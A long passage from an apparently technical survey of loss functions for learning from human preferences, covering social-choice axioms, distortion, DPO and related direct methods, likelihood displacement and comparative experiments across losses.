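With a free score for every response, the Borda count ranks one response above another whenever everyone prefers it, because the preferred response also does at least as well against every other response. The hinge loss can fail to do this. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, 90% prefer both to each of eleven other responses, which are equally popular, and all pairs are equally common. The hinge loss gives A and B the same score, because raising A's score above B's would add more loss on A's pairs with the other eleven responses than it would remove on its pair with B.

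Reward models don't have a free score for every response, because they compute scores from features that responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and test them against two requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it scores higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if majorities on all the pairs form an order that some score can produce, the learned score produces it.

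They prove that minimising a convex loss can violate both, even when people compare every pair and each person ranks responses by their own weighted sum of the features. The theorem covers the logistic, exponential, hinge and squared losses. The proof gives one group of voters feature weights of (1, 1), which rank two of the responses in the wrong order. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note this error in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, and a larger second weight fixes it.

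A small example, adapted from a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy, shows how unanimity can fail. Four answers have these levels of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| R | 1 | −6 |
| S | 2 | −11 |

Two thirds of raters judge only by helpfulness and the other third only by harmlessness, and all pairs are equally common. Everyone prefers Q to P because Q is both more helpful and more harmless. The logistic loss nevertheless gives helpfulness a weight of −0.37 and harmlessness a weight of −0.15, so Q scores below P. Any new answer that improved on an existing one in both qualities would also score below it.

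P and Q are so close that they can be treated as one point with a score of zero. If the other two scores were free, the logistic loss would set R to 0.52 and S to 0.88. Moving from P to R adds one unit of helpfulness, removes six of harmlessness, and raises the score by 0.52. Moving from R to S adds the same helpfulness and removes only five units of harmlessness, but raises the score by only 0.36. A weighted sum can match both increases only if harmlessness has a negative weight, and helpfulness must then have a negative weight too. The unanimous preference for Q over P hardly affects the result because the gap between them is only 0.001. If the gap were 0.01, the violation would disappear.

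Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem. Ge and colleagues find that the weighted sum that misorders the fewest comparisons can also violate unanimity. Replacing each pair's votes with a single vote for the majority's choice restores majority consistency, but they prove that no rule based only on those majority choices can guarantee unanimity when scores are weighted sums. Their own method satisfies both requirements by filling the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a weighted sum could place there without violating unanimity and chooses the one that beats the most rivals by majority.

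Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They build each counterexample for a model of a given size, using more responses for larger models, so the result gives little evidence of how often large models fail on ordinary data. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

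They also find that the right data can restore unanimity for weighted sums. Each comparison defines an arrow from one response's features to the other's, and they write the loss as a function of the rejected score minus the preferred one. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two voters differ, then any convex, nondecreasing loss that is bounded below and has a positive slope at zero respects unanimity. If the lengths vary with direction, the guarantee can fail. Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data. Developers could rescale the lengths, but covering all directions equally might require new comparisons.

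Nasipuri and colleagues instead measure how far the scores must depart from a weighted sum to meet both requirements. They add a correction to each response's score and minimise the total size of the corrections. New responses have no correction, so a second version of the method also penalises violations by the weighted sum alone. On a dataset of human judgements with labels for each annotator, the second version's weighted sum had 16% fewer violations in total than one fitted with the logistic loss.

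### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) evaluates methods by utility instead of axioms. In its model, each user gives each response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)), where k sets how consistent the choices are. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that a method can achieve only half the best possible average utility.

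If choice probabilities were linear in utility, a response's total wins would rise in a straight line with its average utility, and the Borda count would find the best response. The sigmoid is curved, so a strong preference counts for less than it should. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

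which is 2.53 at k = 5. Even the best method could then achieve as little as 39% of the possible average utility.

The analysis compares the standard pipeline with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time against any other model's. Without a limit on how far the model can move from the reference, the standard pipeline's distortion is at least about k and at most of order k², while Nash learning's is about k/2, the lowest possible. With a limit on the KL divergence, Nash learning's distortion stays at about k/2, but the standard pipeline's can grow exponentially in k, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as the standard pipeline in this analysis.

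These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show that Nash learning serves a typical population better. In our example, Nash learning would always produce A if nothing kept it near the reference model, because A beats both alternatives. A would be the wrong answer for the second population above, where its average utility is −3.4.

### Dropping the single score

A network that takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly can reproduce all three probabilities in the example, as well as cyclic preferences. Every strictly proper loss is then minimised by the same predictions, so the choice among them again depends on training behaviour, finite data and label errors. The hinge, ramp and sigmoid losses still recover only the majority's choice on each pair.

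The developer has to choose a separate rule for selecting a response from the network's predictions, and can change that rule without refitting the network. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise probabilities are enough to compute the Borda count or the number of majority wins. They aren't enough for rules that depend on full rankings, such as counting first places.

One family of rules uses the win rate, the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from a fixed source, called the anchor. Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that preference data alone justify only evaluations of this form. It requires an evaluation to respect both people's preferences and how often the model produces each response, and proves that evaluations of any other form fail to respect one or the other. For example, accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons ignores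 whether the model would ever produce the responses being compared.

The paper allows any h-win rate, which applies a function h to each preference probability before averaging, so the result still leaves h to be chosen. Suppose one response beats each of two equally common anchor responses 90% of the time, while another beats them 99.9% and 70% of the time. The first response has the higher plain win rate, 0.90 to 0.85, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 3.88 to 2.20. As noted earlier, the standard pipeline implicitly uses log-odds when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

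The choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of h. In the three-response example, the plain win rate is higher for B if C makes up more than one ninth of the anchor's responses, and higher for A if C makes up less. A score fitted to pairs from the anchor has the same threshold.

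## What changes when the loss trains the language model directly?

In direct training, the score difference z comes from the language model's own probabilities. There is no second stage with its own penalty for moving away from the reference model, so one loss has to both fit the comparisons and keep the model near the reference.

### From a loss on scores to a loss on the language model

The implicit reward writes each score in terms of the language model's probabilities, so the difference between two scores is

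r(A) − r(B) = βρ, where ρ = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

This step doesn't depend on how r was fitted. Tang and colleagues therefore take any loss f on score differences, replace the difference with βρ, and train the language model to minimise the average of f(βρ). They call this family Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO). The family includes DPO, IPO and SLiC, as well as previously unpublished methods that use the exponential, squared hinge and Savage losses.

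In the earlier example of direct training, where β is 0.1 and z is 0.21, ρ is 2.08. The loss on that pair is 0.59 for DPO (logistic), 0.63 for IPO (squared) and 0.79 for SLiC (hinge).

Tang and colleagues prove that direct training and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum. A language model that globally minimises the average of f(βρ) is also the optimal model under the KL penalty for a reward that globally minimises the average of f on score differences. The proof matches each language model π with the reward β log(π/π_ref), and each reward with its optimal model under the KL penalty. A model and its matching reward have the same loss, so if one minimises its loss, so does the other.

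The theorem assumes that a global minimum exists, the network can represent it and training reaches it. The logistic loss has no finite minimum when one response wins every comparison. If the data omit some responses, many models share the lowest loss, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call the equivalence "folklore" because it requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Supervised learning can guarantee only a small average error on responses like those in the data.

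### The penalty inside the loss

To see how the loss keeps the model near the reference, Tang and colleagues expand it around ρ = 0, where training starts:

average of f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β × (average of ρ) + ½f″(0)β² × (average of ρ²)

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the second term falls as the preferred responses become more likely relative to the rejected ones. The last term is smallest when ρ is zero for every pair, meaning the model's odds between the two responses equal the reference model's, so it penalizes departures from the reference.

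The relative strength of the two terms depends on c, the absolute value of f″(0)/f′(0). Completing the square turns the expansion into (cβρ − 1)², apart from constants. So near the start of training, every smooth loss with a positive c behaves like IPO with cβ in place of β.

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 |
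| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, DPO with β at 0.2 should therefore resemble IPO with β at 0.1. The expansion fails for the hinge loss, which is a straight line near zero. Its restraint comes entirely from the corner at z = 1, which derivatives at zero don't capture. The sigmoid loss and all other smooth symmetric losses also have no second-order term, because their curvatures at z and −z cancel.

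The approximation is accurate only when z is small. For the logistic loss, it gives 0.318 at z = 1, where the true value is 0.313, but at z = 4 it gives 0.693 instead of 0.018. The two terms balance at z = (2p − 1)/c, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. For the logistic loss, this formula gives z = 0.8 at p = 0.7, close to the exact 0.85, but at p = 0.99 it gives 1.96 instead of 4.60.

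### Tails and the choice of β

Further from zero, the effect of the loss depends on its tail. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment described earlier, using six losses. At β = 1, the losses that never stop raising z (logistic, exponential and Savage) produced a model that always gave the winning response. The losses that stop raising z past a certain point (hinge and squared hinge) or push it back down (squared) kept the model closer to the reference.

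The same β therefore means different things under different losses. For a single pair with unlimited labels, we can calculate how much larger β must be than under the squared loss to give the same ρ:

| Share preferring A | Logistic or Savage | Exponential | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| 1 | no β is enough | no β is enough | 1 |

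The first row agrees with the expansion for the smooth losses because z stays small when people split almost evenly. As people agree more, the logistic loss needs a larger β and the hinge loss needs a smaller one, so no single conversion factor works for a dataset with both close and lopsided pairs.

Tang and colleagues compared the losses on a summarisation task. With a small β, the choice of loss hardly affected how far the trained model moved from the reference. With a large β, the KL divergence was lowest for the squared and squared hinge losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The squared and squared hinge losses performed best at a β of about 1, while most of the others performed best at about 10.

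Based on c alone, the exponential loss should have behaved like the squared loss, and the hinge loss should have been the weakest. The tails predict the exponential loss's behaviour better. A large β multiplies ρ, so even a small change in the model moves z out of the range where the expansion holds. This makes the expansion least useful when a developer wants a strong penalty. Comparing two losses at the same β partly measures how closely each keeps the model to the reference, so β needs to be tuned separately for each loss.

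### Whose responses the penalty covers

The KL divergence is an average over the trained model's responses, whereas the second-order term averages ρ² over the responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that this is the essential difference. If the pairs came from the trained model, the gradient of the squared penalty would equal that of the KL divergence, up to a constant factor.

Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset contains only A and B. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the odds between A and B stay even, so ρ and the dataset penalty are both zero. But the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, because the model now produces C 90% of the time instead of 10%.

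Tang and colleagues built a counterexample where the data do overlap with the model's responses. The reference distribution is a mixture of three bell curves on a line, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The dataset comes from three narrower bell curves with randomly chosen centres. Training can only shift the whole reference distribution along the line. Both penalties are zero when there is no shift, but the dataset penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some of them large. Gradient descent on that penalty could settle in one of these minima and leave the model far from the reference.

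Direct training starts at the reference model, so it doesn't have to return there from a distant minimum. Near the start, the dataset penalty and the KL divergence also tend to move together. Tang and colleagues tracked both during training on summaries and found that they rose together at large β, but were less closely related at small β as the model moved away from the reference. They describe the KL divergence as varying by an order of magnitude more than the dataset penalty, but in the range they highlight, both grew by a factor of about 100 and the KL divergence was about ten times larger throughout. A developer who watches only the dataset penalty can therefore follow the trend for a while but can't tell how far the model has moved.

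### When both responses lose probability

A loss that depends only on z rewards a larger gap between the two responses, even if the preferred one becomes less likely. If the preferred response's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the rejected one's falls from 0.4 to 0.01, the odds between them rise tenfold, and any loss that is decreasing in z improves. The total probability of all other responses rises from 0.2 to 0.89.

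In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred responses. They trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to harmless answers, such as "yes" in lower case. But when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. Conflicting examples or long responses can't explain the result, because there was only one prompt and each answer was a single token (the unit of text that a model predicts).

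Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how the network represents words. A language model computes an internal vector for the text so far and multiplies it by a vector for each possible next token. The product is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the internal vector along the difference between their vectors. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher logit.

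A one-dimensional version shows how the opposite answer can benefit. Let the token vectors be single numbers, 3 for "Yes", −3 for "No" and −4 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training raises the internal number. Raising it by 0.1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.4 and that of "No" by 0.3, which is the widening that the loss rewards. It also raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.3. (The example holds the token vectors fixed, although real training changes them too.)

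If each response had its own free logit, one gradient step on a single pair would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. The fall in its probability comes from parameters that responses share. The slope of the loss only scales a pair's gradient, so with very small steps every decreasing loss moves the parameters along the same path, and the choice of loss affects only the speed and the stopping point. The hinge and squared losses stop at z = 1, which may limit the damage, but with β = 0.1 that still means ρ = 10. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and the GPO family, and they report similar results from repeating the one-word experiments with IPO.

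A score derived for longer responses measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses are. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The pairs in a dataset were ranked by this score, and separate models were trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict how much probability the preferred responses lost.

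The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the models with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training had to widen the gap between two similar responses. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a smaller Gemma model. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall.

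Adding a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response also prevented the fall, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering. This term isn't a function of z, so no choice of f can reproduce it. The original SLiC contains a similar term.

A developer may also want displacement. In an example from Song and colleagues, the features of three responses lie evenly spaced on a line, and the data contain only comparisons between the middle response and the worst. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and training raises the odds of the middle response over the worst by a factor of 2.7. The shared features raise the odds of the best over the middle by the same factor. The middle response, which people preferred, falls from 0.33 to 0.24, and the best one, which was not in the data, rises to 0.67. The algebra is the same as in the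 "Yes" and "No" example, and whether the result is good depends on whether people's preferences continue in the same direction along the network's features.

The problem remains open, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it a critical issue for direct methods in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They argue against fitting a fixed loss to ambiguous pairs and instead treat each pair as a signal about which of two models is better. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimiser to address the related "squeezing effect", where lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whatever is already most likely under the model.

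Theory about learning with the logistic loss doesn't rule out displacement either. Wills, Li and Ying (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a low excess logistic loss leads to high contextual preference accuracy, meaning the model has shifted its odds towards the preferred response in most pairs. They don't treat this accuracy as a complete measure of the quality of the model's outputs, and the OLMo model that learned to answer "Yes" illustrates why.

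### Responses missing from the data

Song and colleagues prove that in DPO and IPO, a small error on the responses in the data can have an unlimited effect elsewhere. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the reference model produces each half the time and never produces C. With β at 0.1, let the trained model's implicit reward be 0.01 too low for both A and B. Each then has a probability of 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to C. The score difference between A and B is still correct, so any loss that depends only on this difference is at its minimum, but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Song and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for other direct methods.

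Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in ten billion, the divergence would be about 1.9 nats. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO would still be weak, because it multiplies the error on the data by a coverage constant, the largest factor by which any candidate model could raise a response's probability above the reference's. That factor could be ten billion here.

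The two-stage pipeline needs less coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them. If no score exceeds R′ in absolute value, the optimal model's average score can be at most 2R′ higher than the reference model's. The optimal model must also do at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. The coverage constant then only has to account for models within that distance. This bound can still be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, it is 20 nats, and a model within that distance can still make some responses vastly more likely than the reference model does.

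Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on responses sampled from the model during training, which need no labels. In a summarisation test, the penalty reduced the KL divergence of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 44.9 to 27.1 nats, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 42% to 46%. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44% to 51%. Sampling uses up some of the computation that direct training saves, but HyPO still needs no reward model.

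### How the loss, the reference and the data interact

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse the choice of loss, data and normalising policy together in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. The normalising policy is the model whose probabilities divide those of the trained model inside ρ. DPO and IPO normalise by the reference model. Other methods normalise by a uniform policy, which amounts to leaving the reference out.

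One theorem bounds the KL divergence from a benchmark model to the trained model, where the benchmark minimises the loss on every pair at once. The theorem assumes that such a benchmark exists, and that the average squared error in the trained model's scores on its own responses is at most C times the average on the data. The bound grows with C and with the excess loss, and shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases.

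The squared loss has constant curvature, whereas the logistic loss's curvature shrinks exponentially as z grows. Once z is large, a big change in the model barely changes the logistic loss, so the model can be far from the benchmark even when its loss is close to the minimum.

To test the theory, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the initial model. They tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, but much further under the logistic loss. By the end, the average ρ was about 73 with the logistic loss and 5 with the squared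 loss. At β = 0.1, a ρ of 73 gives a z of 7.3, where the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.0007, while the squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere.

This is good evidence that long training does less harm with the squared loss, but weaker evidence that the squared loss is better in general. Stopping the logistic run at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse, and the largest β in the test was well below the value of about 10 that suited the logistic loss in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The theorem also measures each loss against its own benchmark. The logistic benchmark is the optimal model under the KL penalty if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The squared loss's benchmark is optimal only if choice probabilities are linear in the reward, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic. The squared loss's tighter bound therefore doesn't guarantee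 a better model, because it bounds the distance to a less suitable target.

With the squared loss, normalising by the reference model gave consistently better summaries than the uniform version. With the logistic loss, the two versions did about equally well against the initial model. When judges compared them directly, they slightly preferred the uniform version early on and strongly preferred the reference-normalised version after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed.

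The derivation above helps explain why the reference matters. Without the reference, ρ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The optimal model is then proportional to exp(r(y)/β), and the reference model serves only as the starting point. The second-order term then pulls the two responses towards equal probability, even if one is fluent and the other is garbled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats removing the reference as a change to the regularisation, not a cosmetic simplification.

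No loss can make up for poor coverage on its own, so Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list the source of the data as a separate design choice from the preference model and the regularisation. They attribute likelihood displacement to particular combinations of the three. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, quantify the effect of poor coverage on methods that learn only from labelled pairs sampled from the initial model. Whatever its loss, such a method needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to estimate the target model's parameters to within ε. Here C measures how poorly the initial model's responses cover those of the target, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between the two models.

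Sampling new pairs from the current model after each round of DPO greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Each round brings the model closer to the target, so the next round's pairs are more informative. The total number of comparisons is then roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R bounds the initial distance. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, that is about 4,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

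The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, scores that are linear in known features, and a fresh batch of accurate labels every round. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the model converges to the judge's preferences, including any mistakes. Kim, Yun and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to spread widely over the features. The number of comparisons needed then no longer depends on C.

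## What do side-by-side experiments show?

Papers that propose a new loss for direct training usually report that the loss beats DPO. These results are hard to combine because the base model, data and judge differ between papers, and the new loss may have been tuned more carefully than the others. Experiments that compare several losses on the same model and data are more informative, especially if every loss is tuned equally.

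### Experiments from 2024

Tang and colleagues compared the logistic, exponential, hinge, squared, squared hinge and Savage losses on a summarisation task. A preference model with 11 billion parameters both relabelled the training data and judged the trained models' summaries, so the labels and the judge agreed by construction, which isn't the case when training on people's choices. For each loss, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, and tested the model every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

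Under every loss, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. The peak win rates were similar and came at similar KL divergences. The exponential loss was slightly ahead, perhaps by chance. Each win rate was measured on only 256 prompts, so its standard error was about 3 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

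In the first experiment, the squared and squared hinge losses peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. For a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the resulting summaries with the starting model's on 2,000 texts. This time almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and peak quality was again similar across losses. The best β therefore depends on the data and the judge as well as on the loss.

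In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models of three sizes on summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. With all three methods, too much training could lower quality, sometimes within one epoch. IPO seemed less prone to this and stayed closer to the reference model at a given β. Both results are expected from IPO's stronger built-in penalty, so they don't show that IPO would still do better if β were tuned for each method.

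In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Holt and colleagues had GPT-4 write new loss functions as code. They trained a model with each one and gave GPT-4 the resulting score before it wrote the next. The loss they selected, DiscoPOP, is

(1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−z)) + s × exp(−z), where s = σ(z/0.05)

Because s switches quickly from 0 to 1 around z = 0, this loss is close to the logistic loss for misordered pairs and the exponential loss for correctly ordered ones. The exponential loss is higher at z = 0 (1, compared with 0.69), so the switch creates a bump in the curve. DiscoPOP therefore slopes upwards at z = 0, and the first training step on a pair pushes z in the wrong direction. It still performed about as well as DPO or slightly better on tasks that weren't part of the search, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve matters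 less than one might expect from the theory.

These experiments have been superseded by later ones that covered more methods, tuned them over wider ranges or repeated the training runs. The later experiments support the finding that well-tuned losses reach similar quality, but mainly for losses that depend only on the score difference.

### Eight methods with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct methods. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method and reported its best result. In one test, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared 500 of its summaries with reference summaries. In another, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on UltraFeedback and answered the Arena-Hard prompts.

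The table shows the win rates. Some losses depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, while others push each response's score above or below a fixed point.

| Method | Loss acts on | Curve | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Difference | Logistic | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Difference | Squared | 91.4 | 19.1 |
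| SimPO | Difference | Logistic, with margin | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Difference | Logistic | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Each response | Sigmoid | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Each response | Logistic | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Both | Logistic and squared | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Each response | Logistic | 87.2 | 13.5 |

Comparing DPO with IPO comes closest to testing the curve alone, because both compute scores from the same ratio to the reference model. Their results differ by 0.2 points on summaries and 0.1 on Arena-Hard, where the 95% intervals extend almost 2 points either way. SimPO and ORPO use the same logistic curve as DPO but compute scores differently. SimPO drops the reference model, and ORPO replaces the ratio with the odds of producing a response.

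All four methods that use only the difference beat all four of the others on Arena-Hard. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they did so on every measure. A perfect separation like this would happen by chance once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. The 3-billion-parameter models showed no clear separation. On math problems, which are graded against exact answers instead of by a judge, the methods that use only the difference did as well as the others or better on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

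The intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs. However, the result doesn't depend on a single setting for each method. On the 8-billion-parameter model, every method that uses only differences had a higher average across its three best settings than any of the other four methods.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the scores' arbitrary zero point. Suppose a prompt's preferred response scores 3 and its rejected response scores 2. The order is already right, but a loss that pushes every rejected response's score below zero keeps lowering the second score. This may use up capacity that the network needs for harder pairs. On easy tasks the network has enough capacity to lower the scores and still order the harder pairs, and on very hard tasks it can't do either well, which would explain why the gap appears only at intermediate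 difficulty. Small controlled experiments support this account, but Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing a prompt's overall bias could be useful in itself.

Changes in procedure often mattered more than the choice of method. The original ORPO and ASFT had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. The original ORPO also combined preference training with imitation of the preferred responses in a single stage. Splitting these into two stages, with imitation first, raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. The gap of almost 9 points between DPO and the original ORPO therefore had little to do with the preference loss.

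The ranking also depended on how well the starting model had learned to follow instructions. When it had been trained on only 1% to 5% of the instruction data, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model. At 3%, even ASFT, the weakest method in the table, beat ORPO and SimPO.

### Repeated training runs

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each to measure variation between runs. The training pairs were the model's own answers to grade-school maths problems, and the test measured accuracy on 1,319 new problems without a human or automated judge. The table shows the variants that most directly change the curve.

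| Variant | Curve | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 49.8 | 2.3 |
| IPO | Squared | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| Hinge | Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 |
| cDPO | Logistic with label smoothing | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| FocalPO | Logistic, reweighted | 47.0 | 3.3 |

None of the variants was significantly better than DPO after a correction for making 19 comparisons. Li concludes that the choice of loss has a negligible effect of about 1 point, but the experiment can't establish that. Runs varied so much that a variant typically needed to gain around 6 points to pass the corrected test, and ORPO's gain of 4.1 points was not significant. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, which is incompatible with that much variation between runs.

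A software fault also fed the training data in the same order for every random seed. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy reported for every variant. After fixing the fault, Li retrained several methods three times each. DPO averaged 49.1 (standard deviation 0.6) and IPO averaged 52.2 (standard deviation 0.2). IPO's advantage looks real at this size and with these settings.

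It didn't carry over to a larger model, as the next table shows. SimPO's position changed even more.

| Model size | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 38.7 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 85.8 |

The largest model was trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, while the smaller models had all their weights updated. Li tested both approaches at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal. But most results at 7 billion parameters come from one setting and have not been confirmed by independent repeats. They show that a ranking from small models can fail on larger ones, but they don't establish that SimPO is the best choice for a large model.

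Variation between runs is also a problem for Zhou and colleagues' test of their non-convex loss, which levels off at a ceiling on misordered pairs. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for 200 steps on batches of eight comparisons and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts.

Of the three settings Zhou and colleagues tried, a = 10 changes the exponential loss least, because the two losses are identical until z falls below −1.6. Yet its win rate of 44.6% against the exponential loss is the furthest of the three from an even split. Chance differences between runs could therefore be as large as the effects the test was meant to measure. The test also has no logistic baseline, so it doesn't show how the new loss compares with DPO. The researchers present it as a toy experiment that can't support firm conclusions.

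### Settings borrowed from another loss

Many comparisons test a loss with settings that suit a different loss. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way to weight individual tokens, uses IPO as a baseline and sets IPO's coefficient τ to 0.1 because that is the value of β for DPO. The paper explains that the original work on IPO gives no recipe for language models.

DPO's β and IPO's τ have different effects at the same value. When both are 0.1 and people split 70 to 30 on a pair, DPO's optimum is a difference of 8.5 between the two responses' log-ratios, while IPO's is a difference of 2.0. IPO therefore holds the model more than four times closer to the reference on such a pair. It may then do worse because its penalty is too strong, or better because DPO's is too weak. Li also set both coefficients to 0.1, so IPO's lead on the small model and its deficit on the large one may both come from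 the penalty's strength rather than the squared loss.

The same problem is sharper for SimPO. Li reports using each variant's published default settings, but lists a β of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searched β from 2 to 10, roughly following the range in the original SimPO paper, and *GAW-PO* takes a β of 10 from the official code.

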